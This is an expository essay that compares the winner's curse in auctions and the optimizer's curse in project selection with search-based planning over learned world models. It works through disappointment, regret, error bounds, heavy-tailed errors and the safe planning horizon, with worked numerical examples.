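# How choosing projects and bidding in auctions differ from search-based planning over a world model

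## Two classical selection errors, and a planner that searches a model

The winner's curse and the optimizer's curse are errors that arise from picking the highest of several uncertain estimates. Economists study the winner's curse in auctions, where the winner tends to be the bidder who overestimated the item's value most. Decision analysts, who help companies and governments choose between projects, study the optimizer's curse, in which the project with the highest estimated value tends to deliver less than its estimate. In both cases, the highest estimate tends to be too high even if each estimate is unbiased, meaning correct on average.

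Planning with a world model is a newer kind of decision that has the same outward form. A world model predicts what follows from a sequence of actions, and it is usually learned from data. A robot or a self-driving car can use a planning program that runs many possible sequences through the model, scores each one, and chooses the sequence with the best score or a blend of the best few.

The same terms apply to all of these decisions. A *candidate* is an option that a person or program has scored before the choice. Its *score* is the value that the analysis or the world model assigns to it, and its *true value* is what it would deliver on average if carried out. The *error* is the score minus the true value, so a positive error is an overestimate. *Disappointment* is the error of the chosen candidate.

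### One item, many estimates

In a common-value auction, the item is worth the same to every bidder, but each has only a private estimate of that worth. *The quest for the perfect auction* (Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, 2020) gives the example of a raw diamond that several dealers want to cut and sell as stones. The resale value will be the same whoever wins, but nobody knows it yet, and the dealers' estimates differ because they have different expertise and different amounts of time to examine the diamond. In a charity auction of a dinner with a celebrity, by contrast, what the dinner is worth to one bidder doesn't depend on what it is worth to another.

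In 1971, Capen, Clapp and Campbell, three engineers at the oil company Atlantic Richfield, described the trouble with common values. In a sale of drilling rights, they wrote, "the highest bidder tends to be one who has overvalued the prize". *On Competitive Bidding* later took this passage as the hypothesis for a mathematical model. Thaler (1988), in *The Winner's Curse*, explains why the winner tends to overvalue the prize. Suppose each company's experts estimate the worth of a tract, and the estimates are right on average. Oil in the ground is hard to measure, so some estimates will be far too high and others far too low. Companies whose experts guessed high will tend to bid high, even if every company bids somewhat below its estimate. The tract therefore tends to go to the company with the most inflated estimate.

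The 1969 sale of leases on Alaska's North Slope, which Thaler takes from the engineers' article, shows how far apart such figures can be. The winning bids totaled $900 million, and the second-highest bids only $370 million. On about a quarter of the tracts, the winner bid at least four times as much as the runner-up. Thaler adds that this does not prove anyone was irrational.

A classroom experiment by Bazerman and Samuelson shows the problem more clearly, because the experimenters knew the true value. They auctioned jars of coins and paper clips, each worth $8, to business students in 48 auctions. The students' average estimate was $5.13, well below the true value, but the average winning bid was $10.01, about $2 above it.

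Evidence from real auctions is harder to interpret. Mead, Moseidjord and Sorensen calculated an average loss of $192,128 per lease across 1,223 leases in the Gulf of Mexico. Hendricks, Porter and Boudreau analyzed the same sales under different assumptions about interest rates and oil prices and found profits, although they too concluded that some firms had probably overvalued their tracts. Kagel and Levin (2001), in *Common Value Auctions and the Winner's Curse*, consider such field data a poor basis for claims in either direction, so they turned to laboratory experiments.

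The winner's curse is the tendency of the winner of an auction to be the bidder who overestimated the item most. Thaler distinguishes winners who lose money from winners who make a smaller profit than they expected. Kagel and Levin instead use the term for a failure to allow for this tendency, and complain that many theorists use it for the size of the effect itself, even among bidders who allow for it fully. The tendency as defined here exists even among sensible bidders, because they still usually win when their estimate is the highest. They protect themselves by bid shading, which means bidding below their own estimate, partly to allow for what winning reveals about that estimate.

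### One analyst, several projects

When a company chooses between projects, one team estimates the value of every project and recommends the one with the highest estimate, without any rival bidders. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that the team should still expect the chosen project's true value to fall short of its estimate. They define a project's true value as the figure an analyst would find with unlimited time, money and computing power. A $50,000 consulting study gives an estimate of that figure, but finding it exactly might cost millions.

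Their simplest example has three projects, each with a true value of 0. The three estimates are independent and unbiased, and each follows a normal (bell-shaped) distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The analyst picks the project with the highest estimate. Since its true value is 0, the disappointment equals that estimate, and the average disappointment is the average of the highest of three draws.

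*Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) derives the curse from the distribution of the maximum. The highest of three estimates lies below some number *v* only if all three do. If Φ(*v*) is the probability that a single estimate lies below *v*, the probability for the highest is Φ(*v*)³. At *v* = 0 this is (1/2)³, or one in eight, so in the other seven cases out of eight the analyst recommends a project whose value was overestimated. The average of this distribution, 3/(2√π) or about 0.85, is the expected disappointment, and it scales with the noise. If the estimates had a standard deviation of $10 million, the analyst should expect the chosen project to fall short of its estimate by about $8.5 million.

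Three unbiased estimates can yield a biased one. Each estimate is unbiased for a project named in advance, but the errors help determine which project is recommended. A large positive error makes a project more likely to be recommended, so the estimate for the recommended project is biased upward.

This can happen even when the three projects are not equal. Let *k* be the project with the highest true value. The recommended project's score is at least as high as *k*'s, or the analyst would have recommended *k*, and its true value is no higher than *k*'s. Its error is therefore at least as large as *k*'s. Because *k* is the same project however the estimates turn out, its error averages zero, so the recommended project's error must average zero or more. The expected disappointment from choosing the highest of several estimates, even when each is unbiased, is called the optimizer's curse.

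Disappointment is greatest when the projects' true values are equal. When the three projects are truly worth −1, 0 and 1, disappointment falls from 0.85 to 0.54, because a project that is truly better than the others needs less luck to come first. Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected a simulation error in their original paper, which had given 0.22 instead of 0.54.

The same calculation applies to an auction in which three bidders each make an independent, unbiased estimate of one item's value, again with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate exceeds the true value by 0.85 on average. The bidders can't pick the wrong item because there is only one, but the analyst can pick a project that is not the best. The value lost by doing so is called regret, which is distinct from disappointment. The analyst also sees every estimate, while a bidder sees only one and learns from winning that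 the others were probably lower.

### A planner that searches a world model

Control engineers were already using models to choose actions in the 1960s and 1970s, mostly with hand-written equations or simulators. A modern world model learns its predictions from recorded experience, such as video paired with a robot's actions. *stable-worldmodel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026), which presents an open-source platform for research on such systems, describes two components. An encoder turns an observation, such as a camera image, into a list of numbers that represents the current state. A predictor takes that state and an action and computes the next state. It can then take the new state and a second action to compute the state after that, and so on for any number of steps.

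Choosing actions with a world model requires a planner, a program that searches for a good plan. A plan is a sequence of actions that the planner can score with the world model and then carry out. The scoring depends on the task. In *V-JEPA 2* (2025), the robot receives a picture of the goal, and a plan scores higher the closer its predicted final state is to the state that represents the picture. Researchers in this field usually speak of minimizing a cost, which is the same as maximizing a score equal to the negative of that cost.

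Qu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SAFER*, describe a planner for a simulated car in enough detail to follow a single decision:

1. The planner proposes action sequences. It draws 128 of them at random around the plan that it made a moment earlier. Each has 16 steps, a tenth of a second apart, with one number for throttle or brake and one for steering. Seven more come from a network that imitates an expert driver, six of them with random changes, which makes 135 candidates.
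2. The world model predicts what would follow from each candidate over the next 1.6 seconds.
3. The planner scores each candidate. It adds up the predicted rewards along the way, adds an estimate of how good the final predicted situation is, and subtracts a penalty that grows with the predicted probability of a collision.
4. It keeps the 16 candidates with the highest scores.
5. It moves the centre of its random draws to a weighted average of those 16, in which higher scores count for more. Then it draws 128 new sequences there and goes through prediction, scoring and selection once more.
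6. The car carries out the first action of the final weighted average. A tenth of a second later the planner looks at the road again and starts over.

The car thus takes ten actions a second, based on 2,700 scores. The final plan is a blend of the best candidates and may not match any one of them, so measuring its disappointment requires scoring the blend as well.

Planners differ mainly in how they use one round of proposals to produce the next. The cross-entropy method samples a batch of action sequences from a normal distribution, scores them with the world model and keeps the best few, called elites. It then fits the distribution to the elites and samples again. After a set number of rounds, it returns the mean of the distribution as its plan. The planner in *LeWorldModel* (2026) uses this method, sampling 300 sequences and keeping 30 elites in each of 30 rounds. The planner in SAFER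 uses a similar method but weights its elites by their scores.

Gradient search starts from one or more action sequences and computes how the score would change if each action changed slightly. It then adjusts all the actions in the direction that raises the score, repeats this many times, and returns the sequence with the highest final score. *CriticJEPA* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) examines one such planner on a simulated maze task, where it begins with 100 random sequences and takes up to 90 gradient steps from each. The paper points out that the planner uses the world model's predictions both to evaluate plans and to construct them. An analyst, by contrast, uses a spreadsheet only to evaluate projects that people have proposed, not to generate new ones that score well.

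There are far more possible plans than possible projects. Five choices at each of ten steps give 5¹⁰, or 9,765,625, different plans. The 9,000 samples that the planner in *LeWorldModel* draws for one decision would be fewer than one in a thousand of these. Five choices per step is also a simplification, because throttle and steering vary continuously and the car's planner therefore has no finite list of plans.

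Researchers who build such planners have noticed the resemblance to decision analysis. Qu and colleagues prove that when a planner takes the highest-scoring candidate from a fixed set, that candidate will on average do worse than its score, even if the world model is unbiased for each candidate. They identify this as Smith and Winkler's result. *Search or Scoring?* (2026) and *When Do Better Visual World Models Make Better Plans?* (2026), two other recent studies of planning with visual world models, also cite Smith and Winkler.

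The proof's argument about project *k* needs a fixed list of candidates, one that stays the same however the errors turn out. The car's planner draws its second batch near the sequences that scored best in the first, so errors in the first round help decide which candidates exist in the second. If the first round overrates late braking, the second will contain more of it. The best plan on the final list is then no longer one that we could have named in advance, and nothing guarantees that its error averages zero. This doesn't remove the disappointment, but its size no longer follows from the simple theorem.

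The errors also differ in how much they share a source. Bidders hire separate experts, while an analyst's estimates may share some inputs. For example, Smith and Winkler mention plans for developing one oil field that all rely on the same estimate of how much oil it holds. A planner scores every candidate with the same world model. The model's predictions are least reliable outside its *coverage*, the states and actions represented in its training data, so if two plans lead into the same unfamiliar situation, the model will probably misjudge both there.

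Companies and planners also learn different things after they decide. Smith and Winkler observe that the true value of a recommended project typically never comes to light; the company sees only one outcome, which also depends on luck. A planner observes the result of each action almost at once, but it usually replaces the rest of the plan before carrying it out, so in ordinary operation it seldom learns how a complete plan would have ended. Researchers can learn more in a simulator. Liu and colleagues repeatedly reset theirs to exactly the same state and carry out a different alternative each time, which an oil company cannot do with a tract of seabed.

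### The three settings compared

| | Common-value auction | Choice between projects | Planner with a world model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who estimates | Each bidder, privately, the same item | One analyst or team, every project | One world model, every plan |
| How many options | One item; usually a handful of bidders with one estimate each | A few, sometimes dozens | Hundreds or thousands of scored plans per decision, out of millions or a continuum |
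| Where the options come from | The seller offers the item before anyone bids | People list the projects before the analysis | The search creates them, and earlier scores steer later proposals |
| How errors are related | Independent in the simplest models, given the item's worth | Partly shared, through common inputs | All from one model, and probably similar for similar plans |
| Whether rivals exist | Yes, and the best bid depends on how they bid | No | No |
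| Whether outcomes are seen | The winner eventually learns what the item was worth | One outcome of the chosen project, often years later | The result of each executed action at once; complete plans seldom, except in a simulator |

Economists and decision analysts have developed remedies for the two curses. Bidders shade their bids. Smith and Winkler advise analysts to treat a high estimate with "disciplined skepticism" and to combine it, by Bayes' rule, with what they expected before the study. A company can also order a fresh estimate of the winning project, or carry out a post-audit, which compares the forecast with the outcome to correct later forecasts. Each remedy was designed for one of the first two columns of the table and assumes some of the conditions listed there. Bid shading, for example, is partly a response to rivals, which a planner doesn't have. A remedy may not work for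 a planner if it depends on a row of the table that differs for planners.

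## Being disappointed and choosing wrongly

A common reply to the optimizer's curse is that disappointment does no harm by itself. If a company picks the best of three projects and earns $50 million instead of the $60 million its analysts had forecast, it has still picked the best project. In *The optimizer's curse*, the statistician Andrew Gelman (2026) similarly writes that the trouble is "not that the optimizer is making bad decisions" but that a naive estimate of the result is too high.

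Suppose two planners use the same world model, but one reports a score for every plan and the other reports only how the plans rank. They carry out the same plans, so they have the same regret, which is the value lost by missing the best candidate. Only the planner that reports scores can be disappointed, because the other never forecast a value.

### When the highest score is the best bet

The reply is right if the errors are independent, the estimates are equally precise, and nobody had a reason beforehand to favor one option. Suppose an analyst knows that one project is worth 0 and another is worth 1, but not which is which. Their estimates are 1 and 2, with normally distributed errors that have a standard deviation of 1. If the project with the estimate of 2 is the better one, both errors are +1. If it is the worse one, the errors are +2 and 0. Two errors of +1 are *e* times (about 2.7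 times) as likely as errors of +2 and 0. The analyst should therefore pick the project with the higher estimate, even though it is certain to be worth less than estimated.

The same calculation works for other numbers. If the true values differ by *d*, the estimates differ by *g*, and each estimate has standard deviation σ, the odds that the higher estimate belongs to the better project are *e* to the power *dg*/σ², which is always more than even. Gupta and Miescke (1986), in *On the Problem of Finding the Largest Normal Mean under Heteroscedasticity*, cite a general theorem that when all estimates are equally precise, no rule that treats the options alike beats picking the highest estimate, whatever the true values are.

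Even the best choice given the estimates can turn out to be wrong. Smith and Winkler's *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007) gives the expected disappointment and the chance of choosing correctly for their example of three projects, now with evenly spaced true values. The last column of the table adds the expected regret, derived from the same assumptions. For a gap of Δ between adjacent true values, the expected regret is Δ[1 − Φ(Δ/√2)] + Δ[1 − Φ(√2Δ)], where Φ is again the probability that a standard normal draw lies below a given number.

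| Gap between true values | Expected disappointment | Chance of a correct choice | Expected regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 0.33 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.27 |
| 0.8 | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.33 |
| 1.0 | 0.54 | 0.73 | 0.32 |
| 1.4 | 0.39 | 0.83 | 0.26 |
| 2.0 | 0.21 | 0.92 | 0.16 |
| 3.0 | 0.07 | 0.98 | 0.05 |

When the projects are equally good, regret is zero. (The 0.33 in the top row counts only one of the three identical projects as correct.) As the gap widens, disappointment falls steadily, but regret rises until the gap is about 0.8 and then falls. Regret is low at small gaps because choosing the wrong project loses little value, even though near-equal projects are easy to confuse. It falls at large gaps because the projects become hard to confuse.

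Differences in precision between the estimates undermine the reply. Suppose one project is very slightly better than two others, and the analyst knows its value almost exactly but has only noisy estimates of the other two. The best project ranks first only if both of the others are underestimated, and the chance of that is one in four. Drawing lots would pick it one time in three. With nine other projects whose estimates are noisy, the chance is 1 in 512, against 1 in 10 for drawing lots. Gupta and Miescke describe this as performing worse than at random. They also report an earlier finding that when the true values are close together, gathering more data on the best option makes the highest-estimate rule less likely to select it.

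In those examples the true values are nearly equal, so choosing wrongly loses little. The loss is larger when the well-understood option is clearly better. Suppose a company can choose either an investment that is certain to be worth 0.5 or one of three projects that are each truly worth 0, with estimates that have a standard deviation of 1. The probability that all three estimates fall below 0.5 is 0.69³, or about 0.33. About two times out of three, then, an inflated estimate leads the company to choose a project worth 0 over the investment worth 0.5.

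A planner compares scores that differ in precision whenever some of its plans stay within the world model's coverage and others lead out of it. One of the unfamiliar plans may rank first only because its score is less reliable. An analyst or planner that allows for this difference may rank the candidates differently.

### Two inequalities

Qu and colleagues prove two inequalities that connect disappointment with regret. Let *b* be the candidate with the highest true value and *c* the one with the highest score, which the planner chooses. Since *c* scores at least as high as *b*,

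true value of *c* + error of *c* ≥ true value of *b* + error of *b*.

Moving the true values to one side and the errors to the other gives

true value of *b* − true value of *c* ≤ error of *c* − error of *b*.

The left side is the regret, which can never exceed the error of the chosen plan minus the error of the best plan. This bound holds for any world model, however biased.

For example, suppose braking early is truly worth 8 and the model scores it at 8.5, while braking late is truly worth 6 and the model scores it at 9. The planner brakes late, so its regret is 2. The model's error is 3 for braking late and 0.5 for braking early, a difference of 2.5. That difference exceeds the regret by 0.5, which is late braking's lead in score.

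The other inequality concerns averages. Imagine that engineers train the world model many times on fresh data and that each time it scores the same fixed list of candidates. Suppose also that the scores are unbiased, so that each candidate's error averages zero over these repetitions. The error of *b* then averages zero, just as it does for the best project on an analyst's fixed list, so it drops out of the two-error bound, which leaves

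expected disappointment ≥ expected regret ≥ 0.

For every choice, disappointment equals regret, plus the chosen candidate's lead in score over the best candidate, plus the error in the best candidate's score. That error averages zero. In the table's row for a gap of 1, the disappointment of 0.54 therefore consists of 0.32 in regret and an average lead of 0.22. When the gap is 0, the whole disappointment of 0.85 is lead, and the reply that disappointment is harmless is entirely correct.

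*Search or Scoring?* states the same result as an ordering, in which the expected true value of the chosen plan is at most the best true value on the list, which is at most the expected score of the chosen plan. With a gap of 1, these figures are 0.68, 1 and 1.22. The forecast for the chosen project is therefore higher, on average, than the true value of even the best project.

These results apply to a planner with some reservations. A planner uses one trained model, whose errors may not average to zero, but the two-error bound doesn't need them to. The bound does assume that the planner carries out the highest-scoring candidate. Qu and colleagues' car planner carries out a weighted average instead, and if that average scores lower than *b*, the bound grows by the shortfall. They prove that the average approaches the highest-scoring plan as the number of samples grows without limit, but note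 that 128 samples are far too few when a plan consists of 32 numbers.

### Why average accuracy says little

The two-error bound depends only on the model's errors for the chosen plan and the best plan. Developers usually judge a world model by its average prediction error over many recorded situations, which can be small even when one of these two errors is large. Suppose a model correctly scores 9,999 plans that each have a true value of 0, and overestimates by 5 one more plan that has a true value of −4. The average error is 0.0005, but the planner picks the bad plan because its score is 1, and gets −4 instead of 0. If the model overestimated every plan by 100, its average error would be far larger, but the planner would pick a best plan every time.

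Wang, Fan and Huang (2026), in *Not All Errors Matter*, produced this effect deliberately. In their simulated grid, an agent must fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. Twelve numbers describe the state. Six matter for the task, such as the positions of the agent and the key, and the other six describe distractions, such as a wandering object. The researchers made models by adding noise to the predictions of the grid's true rules. One model had noise only in the irrelevant numbers, and another had it mostly in the relevant ones. Their total prediction errors were within 1% of each other, but the agent reached the goal in 97% of attempts with the first and 37% with the second. Over 55 models, the rank correlation between total error and success was −0.25, against −0.84 for the error in the relevant numbers. The planner judged predicted states by the six relevant numbers alone, so noise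 in the others could not affect its choices. The experiment therefore proves that total error can mislead, but it doesn't measure how often that happens.

Evidence from ordinary learned models supports this. *When Do Better Visual World Models Make Better Plans?* saved a planner's final candidates for each starting state and carried out 128 of them in a simulator, to check which candidate each version of a world model would have chosen and how good that choice was. Six existing combinations of model and task were trained further, each in three ways. Prediction error fell in all 18 cases, but the choices improved significantly in only 7. In one case, where the task was to push a T-shaped block into position, a 23% drop in error closed half of the gap between the model's choices and those it would have made with perfect predictions. In another, where the task was to move a cube, error also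 fell by 23%, but the chosen plans got no better. Training had changed 80% of the choices for the cube, but 13% improved, 16% got worse, and the rest were ties.

The paper explains the contrast by separating out the part of the error that can reorder candidates. Adding a constant to every score, or multiplying every score by the same positive number, doesn't change which plan ranks first. The two-error bound can therefore be applied to the errors that remain after shifting and rescaling the scores to match the true values as closely as possible. If the largest remaining error has size *r*, the regret is at most 2*r*. In separate test data, improvements in choice tracked reductions in this kind of error (rank correlation 0.82) more closely than reductions in ordinary prediction error (0.61). However, the bound measures regret as distance from the goal in the model's internal representation,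 which may not match distance in the task itself.

Many evaluations measure only how well a model predicts the next step, which is even further from what a planner needs. *How Latent Transition Geometry Matters for Planning in World Models* (2026) compares models on 300 candidate sequences of five steps and finds that models with similar one-step errors can have very different regret. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026) retests three trained versions of LeWorldModel on a task with two rooms. When the goal was further away, planning with either of the two versions with the lowest one-step error did worse than taking random actions. The versions also differed in how much of the past they took into account, so their accuracy may not explain this result.

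### World models that reverse a ranking

An inaccurate world model could still rank every option correctly. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) examines when this is possible. The options it considers are policies, which give the probability of each action in each state and so, unlike a plan with a fixed sequence of actions, can react to what happens. A policy's value is the total reward it earns on average, with a reward *t* steps ahead multiplied by γ*ᵗ*, where the discount factor γ is below 1. The paper calls a world model exploitable if some policy has a higher true value than another but a lower value under the model.

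The main theorem concerns large sets of policies, meaning sets that contain some policy together with every policy that differs from it only slightly in its action probabilities. On such a set, a model is exploitable unless it ranks all policies in their true order or gives them all the same value. Any model that gets the order wrong must get some pair wrong, but that error could be just a tie, where the model rates two policies as equal when one is really better. The theorem shows that on a large set, unless the model rates all policies as equal, it must also rate some worse policy above a better one.

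The proof relies on the fact that a policy's value changes smoothly with its action probabilities, both in reality and in the model. If a small change to some policy would raise its true value but lower its value in the model, then a small step in that direction and a small step in the opposite direction give two policies that the model ranks in the wrong order. If no such change exists anywhere in the set, the two values always rise and fall together, and the paper proves that the model must then rank all policies correctly.

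This result is weaker than the paper's title might suggest. Suppose policies A, B and C are truly best, second and third, and the model ranks them A, C, B. The model is exploitable, but a planner that uses it picks A and has no regret. The reversed policies may also differ very little, as they do when the proof builds them from two tiny steps. The theorem also covers sets that contain only nearly optimal policies, so reversals occur among good options too. But if every policy in the set is truly within 0.1 of the best, confusing two of them causes a regret of at most 0.1.

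The proofs also assume finitely many states and actions, but a car's throttle and steering vary continuously. A planner compares a finite batch of action sequences, and that batch is not a large set in the theorem's sense.

Earlier work showed that, apart from degenerate cases, for any finite set of policies there is an imperfect reward function that ranks them differently from the true one without reversing any pair. The paper shows by counterexample that there is no such general guarantee for world models. Its example has two states and three policies, one earning a reward in both states, one in neither, and one in a single state. Every model ranks these policies in the same order, whatever it predicts about movement between the states. No imperfect model can therefore rank them differently without reversing a pair, but no model can reverse a pair either. The lack of a general guarantee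 is therefore not evidence that planners choosing from a finite list of policies will choose badly.

The two-error bound implies that a planner choosing from a finite list must pick the best candidate if every error is smaller than half the gap between the best and second-best true values. A planner's search will often fail to meet this condition because it gathers many nearly equal candidates in its final rounds, although choosing wrongly among near-equals loses little value.

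### The safe horizon

The paper also examines when a model can avoid *large* reversals. It counts a reversal as larger than ε only if one policy is truly better by more than ε and the model rates the other higher by more than ε. Rewards lie between 0 and 1 per step. The effective horizon *h* = 1/(1 − γ) is roughly the number of future steps that matter, so γ = 0.9 corresponds to 10 steps. The model's inaccuracy δ is the largest difference, over all states, actions and sets of next states, between the model's probability of reaching the set and the true probability.

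A known result, the simulation lemma, limits how far the model can misjudge any policy. The error is at most

*D* = *h* − *h*/(1 + (*h* − 1)δ).

If the model reverses two policies by more than ε on both sides, its errors on the two must add up to more than 2ε. Since neither error can exceed *D*, this requires *D* to be greater than ε. Solving *D* = ε for *h* gives the longest horizon at which reversals larger than ε are impossible, which the paper calls the safe horizon:

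*H* = ½[(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)].

With δ = 0.01 and ε = 1, the safe horizon is 11 steps. A model ten times as accurate (δ = 0.001) extends it only to about 33. Under the paper's simpler, more cautious rule, the horizon should stay below √(ε/δ), which is 10 steps in the first case and about 32 in the second.

Beyond the safe horizon, the loss can be severe. In the paper's worst case, one state gives a reward of 1 at every step and the other is a dead end with no reward. In the rewarding state, one action always stays there, while the other leads to the dead end with probability δ. The world model swaps the two actions. With δ = 0.01 and an effective horizon of 100 steps, always taking the safe action is worth 100 and always taking the risky one about 50. A planner that uses this model takes the risky action and loses about half the achievable value, although no probability in the model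 is off by more than 1 percentage point.

Within the safe horizon, a planner's regret can still exceed ε. For example, with ε = 1, one policy might truly be better by 1.5 while the other scores 0.1 higher in the model. The planner then picks the worse policy and loses 1.5, but this doesn't count as a reversal larger than ε because the gap in the model is only 0.1. The two-error bound limits the regret to 2*D*, which is at most 2ε within the safe horizon.

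The formula is hard to use with a learned model because δ depends on the worst prediction for any state-action pair, including those outside the model's coverage. If the model is completely wrong about even one such pair, δ is 1 and the safe horizon shrinks to 1 + ε steps. Many world models also predict a single next state instead of a range of possibilities. If the true next state is also certain but differs from the prediction by even a millimeter, the model gives it a probability of 0 instead of 1, which again makes δ equal to 1.

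## From a few alternatives to a vast action space

Smith and Winkler's analyst compares three projects, while the planner in *LeWorldModel* scores 9,000 plans for a single decision. If all the options are equally good and the errors in their estimated values are independent and normally distributed with equal variance, the planner's expected disappointment is only about four and a half times the analyst's. Adding options increases disappointment much more when one of these assumptions about the errors fails.

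### The largest of *n* errors

When all options have the same true value, disappointment equals the largest error. The table gives the average disappointment for *n* independent normal errors with a standard deviation of 1, next to a common approximation. The last column is for errors from a Cauchy distribution, which is also bell-shaped but has much heavier tails.

| Number of options *n* | Normal errors: average maximum | √(2 log *n*) | Cauchy errors: median maximum |
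|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.85 | 1.48 | 1.3 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 2.15 | 4.7 |
| 30 | 2.04 | 2.61 | 14 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 3.72 | 459 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86 | 5.26 | 459,000 |

With normal errors, the largest error among a million options is typically only about three times as large as the largest among ten. The probability that a normal error exceeds *v* standard deviations falls roughly as *e* to the power −*v*²/2. The largest of *n* errors tends to lie near the value that one error in *n* exceeds, so setting this probability equal to 1/*n* gives *v* ≈ √(2 ln *n*). Doubling *v* therefore requires raising *n* to the fourth power.

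The approximation is too high at every size in the table. DasGupta, Lahiri and Stoyanov (2014), in *Sharp Fixed n Bounds and Asymptotic Expansions*, recommend abandoning it unless *n* is "fantastically large". The formula (0.2069 log log *n* + 0.942)⁴, from Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*, is much closer for up to 100 million options. It gives 3.83 for 9,000 plans and 5.29 for all 9,765,625 plans with five choices at each of ten steps. Scoring every plan instead of 9,000 would therefore add only about 1.5 standard deviations to the disappointment.

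More options also tend to include better ones. Suppose the true values and the errors are both normal with a standard deviation of 1. On average, half of the highest score is then true value and half is error. With ten options, the chosen one is worth 1.09 on average and falls short of its score by 1.09. With a million, both figures are 3.44, so the planner carries out a much better plan even though the shortfall is larger. Regret also rises, from 0.45 to 1.42, because the value of the best available option increases by more than the value of the chosen one.

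*Search or Scoring?* also proves a limit on regret in this setting. For a fixed list and unbiased errors with tails no heavier than a normal distribution's, expected regret is at most 2σ√(2 log *n*), where σ measures the spread of the errors. The earlier inequality between regret and disappointment halves this limit, because disappointment cannot exceed the largest error, whose average is at most σ√(2 log *n*).

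The figures in the table apply to independent errors. One world model's errors on different plans are correlated, so the effective number of alternatives can be far smaller than the number of plans. The effective number is the number of independent estimates that would produce the same expected disappointment.

### Heavy tails

The chance that a Cauchy error exceeds *v* falls only in proportion to 1/*v*. The table gives medians because the distribution has no mean. DasGupta and colleagues show that the median of the largest error grows in proportion to *n*. Less extreme distributions lie in between. If the chance falls as 1/*v*³, the largest error grows as the cube root of *n*, so it is about 46 times as large with a million options as with ten.

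Knowing the standard deviation of the errors is therefore not enough. *Goodhart in the Planner* (Bakshi and Bose, 2026) shows that, if nothing else is known about the errors, the top plan's error can be as much as √(*n* − 1) standard deviations above the average error of *n* plans. For 9,000 plans, that is about 95 standard deviations. The earlier example of 10,000 plans, in which the model overestimates a single plan by 5, reaches this limit, because the standard deviation of the errors is only 0.05 and the bad plan's error is 100 times that.

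With heavy enough tails, selection can become useless. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, treat each score as a true value *V* plus an independent error *X*. They keep only the options that score above a threshold *t* and raise *t* without limit. The average true value of the remaining options falls back to the average of all options if three conditions hold:

- *V* has a finite mean.
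- *X* is subexponential, which means that when two independent errors have a very large sum, one of them is almost always very large by itself.
- The tail of *V* is sufficiently lighter than that of *X*: for some *p* > 1, *t*ᵖ times the chance that *V* exceeds *t*, divided by the chance that *X* exceeds *t*, goes to zero.

Under these conditions, an option with an extreme score is almost certainly an ordinary option with a huge error. If instead the tail of *X* falls faster than any exponential, as a normal tail does, and *V* has no upper limit, the average true value of the remaining options grows without limit.

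Kwa and colleagues also looked at two reward models, which score text from language models, and found mostly light-tailed scores. This suggests that the errors in those two models are light-tailed, but it is not evidence about world models.

Selection does harm only if, among the options that the search favors, a higher score goes with a lower true value. This can happen even when errors are independent and equally precise. *Reward Selection with Noisy Observations* (Azizzadenesheli, Dang and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which an option is worth −1 or 1 and its error is −10 or 10. An option that scores 9 must be worth −1, and one that scores −9 must be worth 1, so the option with the lower score is worth more.

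Bakshi and Bose give an exact condition for when harder search hurts planners that weight each plan in proportion to *e* to the power η × score, where a larger η means a harder search. As η rises, the average true value of a plan drawn with these weights changes at a rate equal to the covariance between scores and true values under the same weights, so it starts to fall when that covariance turns negative. This can happen even when a model ranks plans well overall, because the weights increasingly favor the highest-scoring plans.

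### One book and many widgets

Even when all errors are normally distributed, having many options can lead to worse choices if some are estimated less precisely than others. Suppose a raffle winner may choose a book worth 10 or one of *n* widgets, each worth 1. The winner's estimates have a standard deviation of 1 for the book and 4 for each widget. The highest widget estimate then averages 1 plus 4 times the average maximum of *n* standard normal errors. For 50 widgets, that maximum averages 2.25, so the highest widget estimate averages 10, the same as the estimate for the book.

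| Number of widgets | Average score of the best-looking widget | Chance of choosing a widget | Expected regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7.2 | 13% | 1.2 |
| 50 | 10.0 | 47% | 4.3 |
| 1,000 | 14.0 | more than 99% | 9.0 |

If the winner's estimates were as precise for widgets as for the book, the best-looking of a million widgets would score only 5.9 on average. Having many options hurts here because the extra options are both worse and harder to judge. With 1,000 widgets, the winner would do far better to ignore the estimates and take the book.

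A few noisy options are enough to cause this. Azizzadenesheli and colleagues consider *n* options whose true values come from the same distribution, so the noisy ones are no worse on average than the rest. They make about 6 log *n* of the estimates extremely noisy and the others exact. For 9,000 options, that is about 55 noisy ones, or 0.6%. The option with the highest estimate is then almost always a noisy one, and its expected value is at most four times that of an average option. Choosing only among the exact options yields at least half the expected value of the best option on the whole list. The gap is large when good options are rare. For example, if each of the 9,000 options is worth 9,000 with probability 1/9,000 and otherwise nothing, picking the highest estimate overall yields at most 4 on average, while choosing only among the exact options yields more than 2,800.

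Kwa and colleagues show that selecting the options with the highest scores can fail even without heavy tails, if some scores are less precise than others. In their example, true values follow a standard normal distribution. The score is exact for options worth less than −1 or more than 1, and has a normal error with a variance of 4 for those in between. A very high score almost always comes from the middle group, since a large error is far more likely than an equally large true value. As the threshold rises, the average true value of the options that pass tends to 1, even though better options exist and are scored exactly. The paper gives the limit as 0, but among the middle options, those worth nearly 1 need the smallest error to pass.

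### Why planners face both problems

A large action space nearly always contains plans that the world model can't evaluate well. Suppose a plan has ten steps with five choices each, and four of the five keep the planner within the model's coverage. Only 4¹⁰ of the 5¹⁰ plans, or about 11%, stay within it at every step, and the share shrinks as plans get longer. *Skill-JEPA* (2026) notes that the scores of the other plans are less reliable. According to *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025), gradient search often proposes such plans because it changes actions solely to improve the score. Even small errors then accumulate as the model predicts further ahead.

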